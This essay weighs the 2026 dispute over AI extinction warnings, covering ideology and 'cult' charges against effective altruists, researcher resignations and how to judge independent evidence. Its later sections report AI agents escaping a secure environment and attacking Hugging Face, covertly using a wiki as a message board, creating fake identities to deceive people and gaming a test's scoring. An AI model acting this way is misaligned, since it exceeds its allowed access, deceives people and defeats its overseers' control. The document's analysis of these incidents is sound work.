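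The Defense Department then posted its slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", over a picture of Trump. In another post it said that the new frontier of AI belonged to "us", not to the doomers. Gold (2026) wrote in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

The following week a memo about the movement circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The memo is therefore evidence of what people around the president were reading, but not a statement of government policy.

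By October the dispute had extended to who should oversee AI companies. World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化* relays a Washington Post report that Trump's allies were adopting some of the safety groups' proposals while pushing the groups aside. Trump put Sacks and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, on his new Super Intelligence Force. Michael had compared predictions of extinction to the philosophy of a death cult. Brad Carson, who co-founded the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accused the president's allies of smearing anyone who wanted meaningful rules.

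The label was still in use that autumn. In November AFP noted that the New York Post had called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and that the Daily Caller, a conservative website, had written of "The AI Doomsday Cartel". The campaign probably didn't reassure many people. Forlini cites a September Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She thinks this concern grew after the campaign began, though Coxon, Amodei and the summer's accidents may have done more to cause it.

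### What Trump's allies argued

According to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, a summary in an Indian newspaper, Sankar's essay opens with Coxon's warning, the claim he was attacking. Two days later, on Fox News, he gave a reason for rejecting it. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) quotes him as saying that a "doomsday cult" had been predicting the end of humanity since the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing". He concluded that its prophecies had "no rooting in a technical reality".

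The point about dates is partly right, since nobody who expected a catastrophe in 2005 got the idea from testing a model built in 2025. But a person can have new evidence for an old belief, and an old forecast becomes more credible when events start to match it. An Economist editorial, republished by the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, observes that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that effective altruists described on blogs years ago. The strength of that evidence depends on how precise the scenarios were and how many others never came true.

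Sankar's remark about technical reality could be a real answer, since it doesn't depend on who gave the warning. He could have supported it by explaining why the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face was not an early sign that developers may lose control of their systems. Instead, in the interview as Townhall quotes it, he based his argument on the belief's age and religious character.

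His argument about money is stronger. His essay describes "overlapping institutions and fortunes", and AI safety funding is indeed concentrated. A few large donors can influence which questions researchers study and who gets a job. That would be a problem even if the donors were right about AI, and more varied funding would reduce it.

He also objects that a small group wants to decide the future for everyone else. This is a value claim that many people who worry about AI would share, but it applies at least as well to the executives who decide how fast to build the technology. When people who warn about AI ask Congress for a law, they are asking elected politicians to decide, which fits poorly with the description of them as a Leninist vanguard.

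Some evidence supports the complaint about unelected influence in Matheny's case. In a 2017 speech he told effective altruists that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" and that even fairly junior posts could carry great influence. Fox's unnamed source called this infiltration. Movements of every kind encourage their members to go into government, and Matheny did so openly. Still, voters may reasonably want to know about officials' commitments. The speech is evidence of what he wanted effective altruists to do, not of whether AI is dangerous.

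Trump's word "hoax" is an accusation of deceit, which conflicts with Sankar's talk of religion, because people who sincerely believe a prophecy are not perpetrating a hoax. A movement could contain both believers and frauds, but then a critic would have to say which Coxon was. Trump's statement that "the robots will not be taking over" is a forecast that makes sense without reference to the speaker, but he gave no reason for it.

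His administration has a better argument, which is that Chinese companies will overtake American ones if the American ones slow down. The Free Press also published a piece that week by the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that slower development would not necessarily be safer. Both count as answers, because they would need a reply even if every warning had been anonymous. But they are objections to slowing down, and someone could accept them completely and still think that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

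Townhall also noted that existing laws already forbid fraud and hacking, whether or not the culprit used AI, and argued that governments should deal with what AI can demonstrably do. This is sensible advice for many harms, but it helps less against irreversible harm, because such laws mostly punish damage that has already happened.

The slogan and the memo are much harder to defend. "Americanism, not effective altruism" contains no checkable claim about AI. The memo accuses the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and "foreigners over citizens", and it lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds among its causes. Curi and Caputo note that it doesn't directly tie these ideas to Amodei, its main target. Caring about shrimp doesn't make an engineer more likely to misread a test log. The memo used such views to discredit people who had warned about AI, though voters might want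 to know about them if effective altruists were writing laws on animal farming.

The most detailed version of the charge is The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. The student newspaper alleges a "premeditated effort" to exploit the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that the Review says 1,300 AI employees signed. It traces the donors to two non-profits that helped organise the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and the careers of people involved in them.

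Some of these ties are solid. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later became a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. Others are weak. The Review counts an organisation where Hedley's colleague Steven Adler had worked, on the grounds that its founder, Jason Crawford, is an effective altruist, but Crawford is much better known for championing technological progress.

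The article gives good reason to think that people with EA ties helped organise the letter. But almost every open letter has organisers, and the plan could have been a response to events. To show premeditation, the Review would need messages or plans from before the attack in July. Its reporters also accept that the attack happened, which is what alarmed many of the people they accuse.

Sacks raised a fair objection about METR. He wrote in September that it was too close to Anthropic to count as independent, and he later said that professional auditors, not non-profits, should oversee AI. Walton would allow an objection about bias here, because an auditor has to be impartial. But the same standard applies to the large consulting firms that Trump's allies prefer. Shortly after Sacks's post, Anthropic announced that it would set up an outside evaluation team with the consultancy Accenture.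 A firm under contract to an AI company also has a reason to keep that company happy, and it may know less than METR about testing AI models.

### Critics on the left

Left-wing writers have made the ideology charge too, often while attacking Trump's version of it. In The Nation, Futrelle calls Sacks's theory a conspiracy theory but argues that effective altruism's excesses are far worse than its worries about AI. He also suggests that Trump denounced the doomers because a slowdown would hurt the stock market. That may well explain the timing of Trump's posts, which followed a fall in chip shares, but it doesn't show that the fears Trump called a hoax are justified.

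In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, an article in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power. If so, that is a good reason to be wary of billionaires who say they must get richer to do good. But it has little to do with an engineer who gives up her shares to report an unfinished test. It also leaves open whether the belief the rich adopted is false or is true and happens to suit them.

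The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the most ambitious version of the argument in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these seven movements share members and ideas, descend partly from twentieth-century eugenics, and inspired the race to build AGI. Unlike Sacks, they put people who warn about AGI in the same camp as those rushing to build it.

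Historians can check whether this account is accurate, but using it to dismiss a warning is the genetic fallacy, since an idea's origins don't decide whether it is true. Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on origins. Engineers test a system against the task they designed it for, so if a company wants to build a system that can do practically anything, nobody can list the conditions under which it has to be safe. This argument gives people who fear AGI a further reason to worry.

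Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts that the concept can help confused outsiders see where some ideas come from, but objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. For instance, an effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist. The White House memo encourages the same mistake by moving from shrimp to "machine minds" to Amodei.

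Some hostile critics describe the other side's beliefs more carefully. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and accuses it of dishonesty. But the review also says that they think superintelligence will kill everyone if someone builds it before safety research has caught up, and that they would welcome a controllable one. A reader who learns this can look for evidence about how quickly safety research is progressing.

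AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, criticises longtermism and the focus on AGI. It hardly mentions the people who hold these views and doesn't call the movement a cult. It takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that talk of superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models already need governing. A worried employee could accept, reject or partly accept this claim about priorities.

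The computer scientist Cal Newport mixes the two approaches. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he says that AI companies are too committed to superintelligence to reform themselves, so outsiders should intervene. He adds that their employees are "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". The employees' motives are relevant to his conclusion because he is predicting how they will behave. But calling them "weird" is a poor substitute for evidence about their behavior, and it is no evidence that superintelligence is a fairy tale.

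### Peter Singer's reply

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the founders of effective altruism, replied to the administration in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He complains that the memo, which was openly opposition research, dug up his most controversial ethical views on unrelated subjects. The memo's author neither explained why Singer held those views nor showed that they had influenced the movement, which makes the attack ad hominem.

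Singer also disputes that effective altruists are obsessed with doom. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 of them, 61 percent would have put the movement's resources towards reducing the present suffering of people and animals. Only 35 percent favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Singer concedes that concern about AI has since grown. He says he has never been an "AI doomer" and has often argued that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction.

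These are good corrections, but much of the column defends the movement rather than the warning. The movement's members could be wrong about AI even if the charities it supports save hundreds of thousands of lives. Singer also says that Michael never explained why a movement that promotes altruism is "dystopian". Michael should have explained this, but a movement's name is not evidence that it does good.

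Singer does address the danger when he mentions the escape of OpenAI's agents and notes that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, was warning about intelligent machines in the 1950s. Turing's warning makes it hard to claim that effective altruists invented the fear. It also supports part of Sankar's complaint, because people were worried long before anyone could test a capable system.

A later post on Singer's newsletter, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), is weaker. It replies by contrasting Trump's poor approval ratings with the support that effective altruism has among people who know what it is, but popularity doesn't determine who is right about AI.

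### The same move against the critics

Sankar works for Palantir, which sells data and surveillance software to the American government and would benefit if the government bought more AI. But his point about concentrated funding would be just as good if someone with no stake in AI had made it. Pointing to his employer doesn't rebut it, any more than pointing to a researcher's grant rebuts the results in a test log. His interest matters when he asks for trust, as when he assures viewers that the predictions have no technical basis.

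The Nation's *Palantir’s Manifesto Promises a Dystopian Future* calls the views of Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, "a convenient philosophy for a billionaire" whose company depends on defence contracts. It reports that Palantir has won $1.9 billion in American contracts since 2008. The article also gives reasons for disliking his proposals, such as reviving the military draft during an unpopular war. Unlike the remark about convenience, those reasons would apply to the same proposals from someone with no financial interest in them.

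Sacks is a harder case, because he advised the president on policy. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that his investment firm had to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings when he took the job. Some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. They were right to ask, since a public adviser is supposed to be impartial. An answer would help people decide how far to trust his advice, but it would not settle whether regulation is a good idea.

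Claims made without an argument deserve more suspicion. One Democratic donor, an entrepreneur who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and their claims about AI safety are "bullshit". He gave no argument in the passage they quote, and his investment is a good reason not to rely on his word alone.

The label "industry voice" also groups together people who disagree with one another. Gebru and Torres fiercely oppose the AI companies, and AlgorithmWatch wants more regulation. Inside the White House, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pushed for closer scrutiny of AI while Sacks argued against it. That disagreement is a reason not to dismiss the whole administration as a front for investors.

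Critics of the Trump administration also accuse it of ideology. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Smith (2026) argues that the administration's AI policy rests on a belief that technology is neutral and its progress inevitable. She quotes Sacks's comparison of stopping technology with "ordering the tides to stop". She goes beyond labelling the policy by identifying what it leaves out, including discrimination by algorithms, and citing a study of American hospitals in which an algorithm assigned Black patients half the care of equally sick white patients. A reader who doesn't care about the administration's philosophy can still check that study and ask why the policy doesn't address the problem.

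A network map could even connect Sankar and the Review to the people they accuse, because Peter Thiel co-founded both Palantir and The Stanford Review and gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. Those ties are no reason to reject what Sankar or the Review wrote.

### Whether warnings incite violence

Another objection is that talk of extinction may drive someone to violence. The Nation mentions that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in 2026. A listener who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may decide that almost anything is justified to stop them.

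This argument is about the consequences of a warning, which don't show whether the warning is true. A true warning can inspire an attack, and ending the warnings would not change how dangerous AI is.

The consequences still matter to anyone deciding whether and how to speak. To blame a particular attack on warnings, a critic needs evidence that the attacker had heard them and acted on them, and was not angry about something else, such as losing a job. The wording of the warning also matters. "My company skipped this test, and regulators should ask for the log" gives people something lawful to do, while "These men will murder your children unless someone stops them" invites violence. A responsible warner will condemn violence and direct people to legislators, courts and regulators.

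A critic who wants AI employees to keep quiet because their warnings could provoke violence still has to estimate how likely the warnings are to be right, and how much harm silence would do if they are. Similarly, if a man in a crowded theatre thinks he smells smoke, people may get hurt in the rush to the exits if he shouts, and whether he should take that risk depends largely on how likely a fire is. Critics also have to consider the effect of their own words, since someone who hears that AI researchers belong to a "death cult" could turn violent too.

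## Looking for support outside the community: the resignations of 2026

Support for a warning about AI counts most when it comes from outside the speaker's community, because outsiders are less likely to share the speaker's mistakes. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted Shyam Sankar's essay on the "dangerous ideology" behind such warnings. It is a good case for seeking outside support. Colleagues, competitors, a company that AI agents attacked and a government institute have all published material relevant to what Coxon said.

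### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from massive amounts of data. He announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reprinted his whole statement. Its main claims were:

- "Neither company is acting responsibly." OpenAI and Anthropic are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".
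- The people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but express fear in private.
- Many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first.
- AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.
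- American companies could now plausibly agree to slow down. Preventing a global race may take costlier steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not be making this decision alone. In a Wall Street Journal interview relayed by Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he described Anthropic's safety efforts as sincere and said things could already be out of control by the end of 2027.

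In his statement, he mentions no particular test, document or decision that he saw. A pretraining researcher is well placed to notice how fast new models are improving but may know little about safety reviews. He was also at Anthropic only briefly. Fortune credited him in a headline with three years there, but according to Financial Express (2026), he split those years between OpenAI and Anthropic and changed companies only in 2026.

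### The colleagues who agreed and the others who left

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track to" find one. Two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

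Coxon gave no probability, but The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) attributed Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent to Coxon. Someone who saw the number under both names could easily count it twice.

Josh Engels announced on 12 September that he had left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. He saw a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years, and added, "I don't know the exact probability". He had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR. Engels had left three weeks before his post, so he can't have been copying Coxon's resignation, though the publicity around it may have influenced when he spoke.

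Two days later Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, wrote that he too had resigned. Asianet Newsable reports that he thought AI could cause the "permanent disempowerment or death of humanity", but that companies could still avoid this by coordinating and slowing down. According to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026), his next job would be to help more people work on preventing an AI catastrophe.

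Both men had seen AI development from inside DeepMind, but the evidence they cited was mostly public. Chughtai pointed to AI's success with hard mathematical problems and to the attack on Hugging Face. Engels mentioned reports of models hacking organisations and hiding what they did, and conceded that perhaps none of these incidents was a major threat by itself. Their statements show how two specialists interpret this evidence, but contain little new information.

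Robert O'Callahan's resignation from Google is more interesting as outside support because he didn't work on safety. His DeepMind team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. "I think AI is already progressing too fast, so I had to quit," he wrote in a statement that thezvi quotes. His resignation suggests the worry has spread beyond the safety teams. But he didn't explain why he thought progress was too fast, and he wrote after Coxon's post had spread widely, so he may have been responding to the same arguments as everyone else.

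### Warnings that the label does not fit

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 because the company was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she wrote that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising built on those disclosures could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* also reports that she suspected OpenAI was already eroding its principles to keep users engaged.

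OpenAI said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig doubted that these promises would last and compared the company's path to Facebook's, according to Tech Brew (2026). Neither her argument nor OpenAI's reply depends on a view about superintelligence, so calling her a doomer would misdescribe her warning. An investigator could check much of her warning by comparing the company's promises with how it later handles users' conversations.

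Alex Turner left Google DeepMind that summer over a Pentagon contract that he thought lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026). His objection was also unrelated to extinction. About 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is closer to Coxon's subject. He had worked there for three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities) and overseen safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He wanted them to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one human mistake couldn't cause a disaster.

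Robinson said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Personnel records could confirm or refute this. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the criticism substantive and said Robinson had not approached the work "from an ideological lens" and, as far as Achiam knew, was not an effective altruist. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by Thezvi, quotes both men and says that Robinson isn't very worried about existential risk. This makes him a valuable witness on whether OpenAI is careful, though he did not work at Anthropic and can tell us little about whether AI will kill everyone.

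OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. This is relevant because stopping a training run gives up some speed, but it doesn't answer the complaint about missing expertise.

### Who had access and who has ties

A person's support for a warning is useful if they had access to the relevant facts and have few ties to whoever gave the warning. An eminent outsider may have few ties but may never have seen the company's records, while the people who examined those records most closely may have trained with the company's safety staff.

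The main public event behind the warnings of 2026 was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Four kinds of source have described that attack or something like it:

- Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.
- OpenAI confirmed this in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August, although the admission was embarrassing.
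- METR and Redwood Research analysed more than 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in its own security tests. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that agents there created fake human identities and used them to deceive people.

The attack also helped prompt "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. More than 1,100 had signed it in July, and the total later reached 1,386. They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Meta chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao.

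| Source | Access | Ties to the community | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems and logs | None obvious | The break-in happened |
| OpenAI's report | Full records of its own agents | Some staff have ties, but the company had reason to play the attack down | OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| METR and Redwood | More than 1,300 transcripts | Close | How the agents behaved and why |
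| UK AI Security Institute | Its own tests of models | Some | Agents have also misbehaved elsewhere |
| "Pacing the Frontier" signatories | Varies from executives to junior staff | Mixed | Many insiders want the option to slow down |
| David Robinson | Safety reports for 12 launches | Weak, according to a colleague | OpenAI is careless about safety |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Long expertise, but no inside view of these companies' current work | Some | Leading scientists take the danger seriously |

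Hugging Face is the most independent source in the table. It had an interest in how people saw the attack, since a victim would rather blame a remarkable new threat than an ordinary weakness in its security. But it reported the break-in before it could have known that the story would help AI safety campaigners. OpenAI, which had different records and different reasons to distort the truth, then confirmed the part that Hugging Face couldn't see.

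OpenAI's confession doesn't mean it discloses everything. Moody describes another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The company apparently knew for months without disclosing it.

METR and Redwood have excellent access and close ties, so critics can fairly ask for someone else to read the same transcripts. But the ties would be more worrying if the investigators had reported the result most favorable to the doomer view. They found instead that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how a test was scored, which is a much less frightening motive than a wish for power.

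The British institute is government-funded but not wholly outside the community. Its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, is the former OpenAI employee who puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. His estimate is not a finding of the institute, whose incident report rests on tests with records the British government can inspect.

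"Pacing the Frontier" has impressively senior signatories. Pachocki and Zhao work for companies that would lose time and money in a slowdown, and neither company is a stronghold of effective altruism. However, people with EA ties helped organise the letter, and executives can have commercial reasons for wanting a government to restrain everybody at once. Signing the letter also doesn't commit anyone to Coxon's forecast. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 1,000 could sign because she worries about cyberattacks.

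Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He had thought general AI was decades away but had shortened his estimate, and he put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. He changed his mind late in a long career, so he didn't simply pick up the belief from a campus reading group. But he and Bengio had endorsed the 2024 letter on the right to warn, so a reader could have predicted their support for Coxon's general worry before Coxon resigned. Their support adds expert opinion but no information about Anthropic or OpenAI.

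Official hearings can make the same people look like new sources. Of the five witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI that autumn, three were Daniel Kokotajlo and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation. The senators' alarm afterwards therefore partly reflected the community's. Legal inquiries may produce more independent evidence, because government lawyers can demand records that no journalist or grant-funded researcher could obtain. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

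### What the attack on Hugging Face supports

The attack is good evidence that AI agents can escape an environment their developers thought was secure, cooperate, and take serious actions nobody asked for. A leading company failed to prevent this and did not immediately recognise that its own agents were responsible. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, so the problem wasn't confined to one careless company. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring.

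These facts make one part of the extinction argument more plausible. Sceptics can no longer say, as they could before 2026, that agents escape control only in thought experiments and artificial tests. They now have to explain why future escapes will remain small.

Most of the argument remains open. To kill everyone, AI systems would need far greater abilities, a reason to use them that way, and enough time before people stopped them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a narrow aim, and people regained control. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it humanizes software and obscures other important issues. An agent that cheats on a test because its training rewarded high scores needs a different remedy from one that has turned against its makers. The damage to Hugging Face would be the same in either case, but the two explanations might lead to different forecasts for more powerful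 systems.

Coxon, Chughtai and Engels all referred to incidents of this kind. If a reader has already raised her estimate of the danger because of the attack, raising it again in full because the attack alarmed these three researchers would count the same evidence twice.

### Evidence on the other side

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 rated the risk of its models going badly wrong as "low". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* quotes a second post in which Hubinger likewise wrote that "the risk from present models is low". He said he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.

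Hubinger can consistently hold both views, just as an engineer can think that a dam is safe at today's water level but will burst if the river keeps rising. But his job gives him only limited evidence for his estimate of more than 10 percent. He has presumably examined Anthropic's present models as closely as anybody, and he finds them fairly safe. His estimate must come mostly from what he expects of systems that nobody has built, where his assumptions matter much more. The company had also raised its rating from "very low", so the trend is in the direction he fears.

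A company has an interest in rating its own products as low-risk. METR reviewed this section of Anthropic's report and questioned its methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. That agreement carries some weight because METR's staff are more likely than most to raise an alarm. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could also veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The review therefore checks Anthropic's reasoning more than its facts, and METR would have missed any alarming test that the internal report left out.

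In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) gives a more fundamental reason for doubt. He expects self-improvement to be "lossy", so putting more AI to work on AI research will bring smaller gains than insiders expect. His reasons are that AI is superhuman at some tasks but poor at others, such as those that need intuition or creativity, and that people will still have to decide how to build models and who gets the computing power. He takes AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure seriously, but considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

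Lambert also thinks that many employees of the leading companies, particularly Anthropic, are out of touch and work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. His version of the ideology charge is better than Sankar's because he accepts that Coxon is sincere, concedes that people like Coxon have repeatedly been right about AI's progress, and offers a technical argument that would hold even if none of them believed in superintelligence. He is also describing the influence of a workplace. Someone with no link to effective altruism could pick up the same outlook after a year among colleagues who talk about the "endgame" every day.

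### Why 100 million views add no evidence

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", which had about 1 million. View counts don't measure the strength of the evidence behind a warning. Coxon's post had about 16 times as many views as Leike's, although Leike had been one of the leaders of the team responsible for working on the problem.

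Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public mood. Americans had turned against data centres during 2026, so they were receptive to a warning about the companies that build them. Publicity also helped. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked AI safety groups beforehand to spread the post, though he has no proof and considers this normal practice. These factors are not evidence for or against the claim that AI will kill people.

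The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the process behind such surges an availability cascade. People hear a claim repeatedly, find it more plausible because it is familiar, and repeat it, which makes it more familiar to others. As Lichtenberg notes, this can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one. A critic can't refute Coxon by pointing out that his post went viral.

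An information cascade spreads a belief through reasoning rather than familiarity. Suppose people decide one after another whether a warning is right. Each has a private hint that is correct two times in three, and can see what earlier people decided but not their hints. The first two decide that the warning is right. The third has a hint that it is wrong, but she can infer that the first two had hints in its favour, so she sensibly agrees with them. Everyone after her is in the same position. If the warning was as likely as not to be right at the start, the first two hints make the odds 4 to 1. Even if a million more people agree, those odds don't change, and there is still a 20 percent chance that everyone is wrong.

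A view is even weaker evidence than a decision in this example, because it doesn't show that the viewer agreed, and hardly any viewers knew anything about Anthropic beyond what Coxon had just told them. Senators Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders were among those who responded. Their reactions matter for what Congress may do, but neither had separate evidence about the danger.

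### What the silence of other employees means

Very few of the thousands of employees at Anthropic and OpenAI commented on Coxon's post. A critic might take this as a sign that most disagree with him, and it would be fairly good evidence of that if employees felt free to speak.

Thezvi reports that current employees of AI companies often don't speak publicly about existential risk. When Palisade Research published interviews on the subject with people from AI companies, most of them were former employees. He says current ones face cultural pressure not to discuss it and sometimes can't get permission, especially at Anthropic. He sympathizes with those who want to speak, so others might describe the pressure as milder. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn for breaking rules about sensitive information, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Even if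 the dismissals were justified, the researchers' former colleagues have probably become more cautious.

Suppose an employee who is free to speak would report a serious problem 60 percent of the time if there was one and 15 percent of the time if there wasn't. If a reader initially estimates a 10 percent chance of a serious problem, the employee's silence lowers that estimate to 5 percent. If pressure from the company cuts both rates by 90 percent, to 6 and 1.5 percent, silence lowers the estimate only to 9.6 percent. A warning is still four times as likely if the problem is real, so it would raise the estimate to 31 percent in both cases.

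Silence from a thousand employees isn't much more reassuring than silence from a few, since they are all under the same pressure. But it isn't evidence that they are secretly terrified either. Some will agree with Coxon, some will think he is wrong, and many will just want to get on with their work. Hubinger, Marks and Benton spoke publicly while working at Anthropic, so the pressure there doesn't keep everyone silent.

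Thezvi points out that discouraging staff from talking about extinction also fits badly with the idea that the companies use such talk as marketing. This is a fair point about employees, but a company might still prefer its chief executive to deliver the message in carefully chosen words.

### Judging Coxon's warning

Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe is the best supported. Hubinger confirmed it in nearly the same words, and Marks and Benton supported the account. Their ties to the community don't matter here, because people are usually the best witnesses to their own beliefs. Even if all three had learned to fear AI from the same reading group, they would still fear it. A critic who says that AI companies are full of doomers agrees with Coxon about this.

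The confirmation has limits. "The people building AI" could mean most of them or only some. Lambert, who rejects the forecast and so has no reason to exaggerate its support, says a substantial group at the leading companies shares Coxon's views, but perhaps not a majority. Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, not the years to 2030. Coxon's remark that executives express more fear in private than in public rests mostly on his word. Private messages could confirm it, but nobody has published them.

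"Neither company is acting responsibly" is a value claim, and the facts support it more strongly for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Robinson's account, the attack on Hugging Face and the apparent delay in disclosing the wiki incident suggest that OpenAI has been careless. Shortly before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems, and Hubinger says the company has no plan for superintelligence. But Coxon himself thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, and the company says it is acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict.

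Someone could accept all these facts and still defend Anthropic on the grounds that, if it stopped alone, a less careful competitor might take the lead and increase the danger. Coxon answers that a private company has no right to take that gamble for everyone else. Readers have to decide between these positions based on their own values, and calling Coxon's an ideology doesn't settle the matter.

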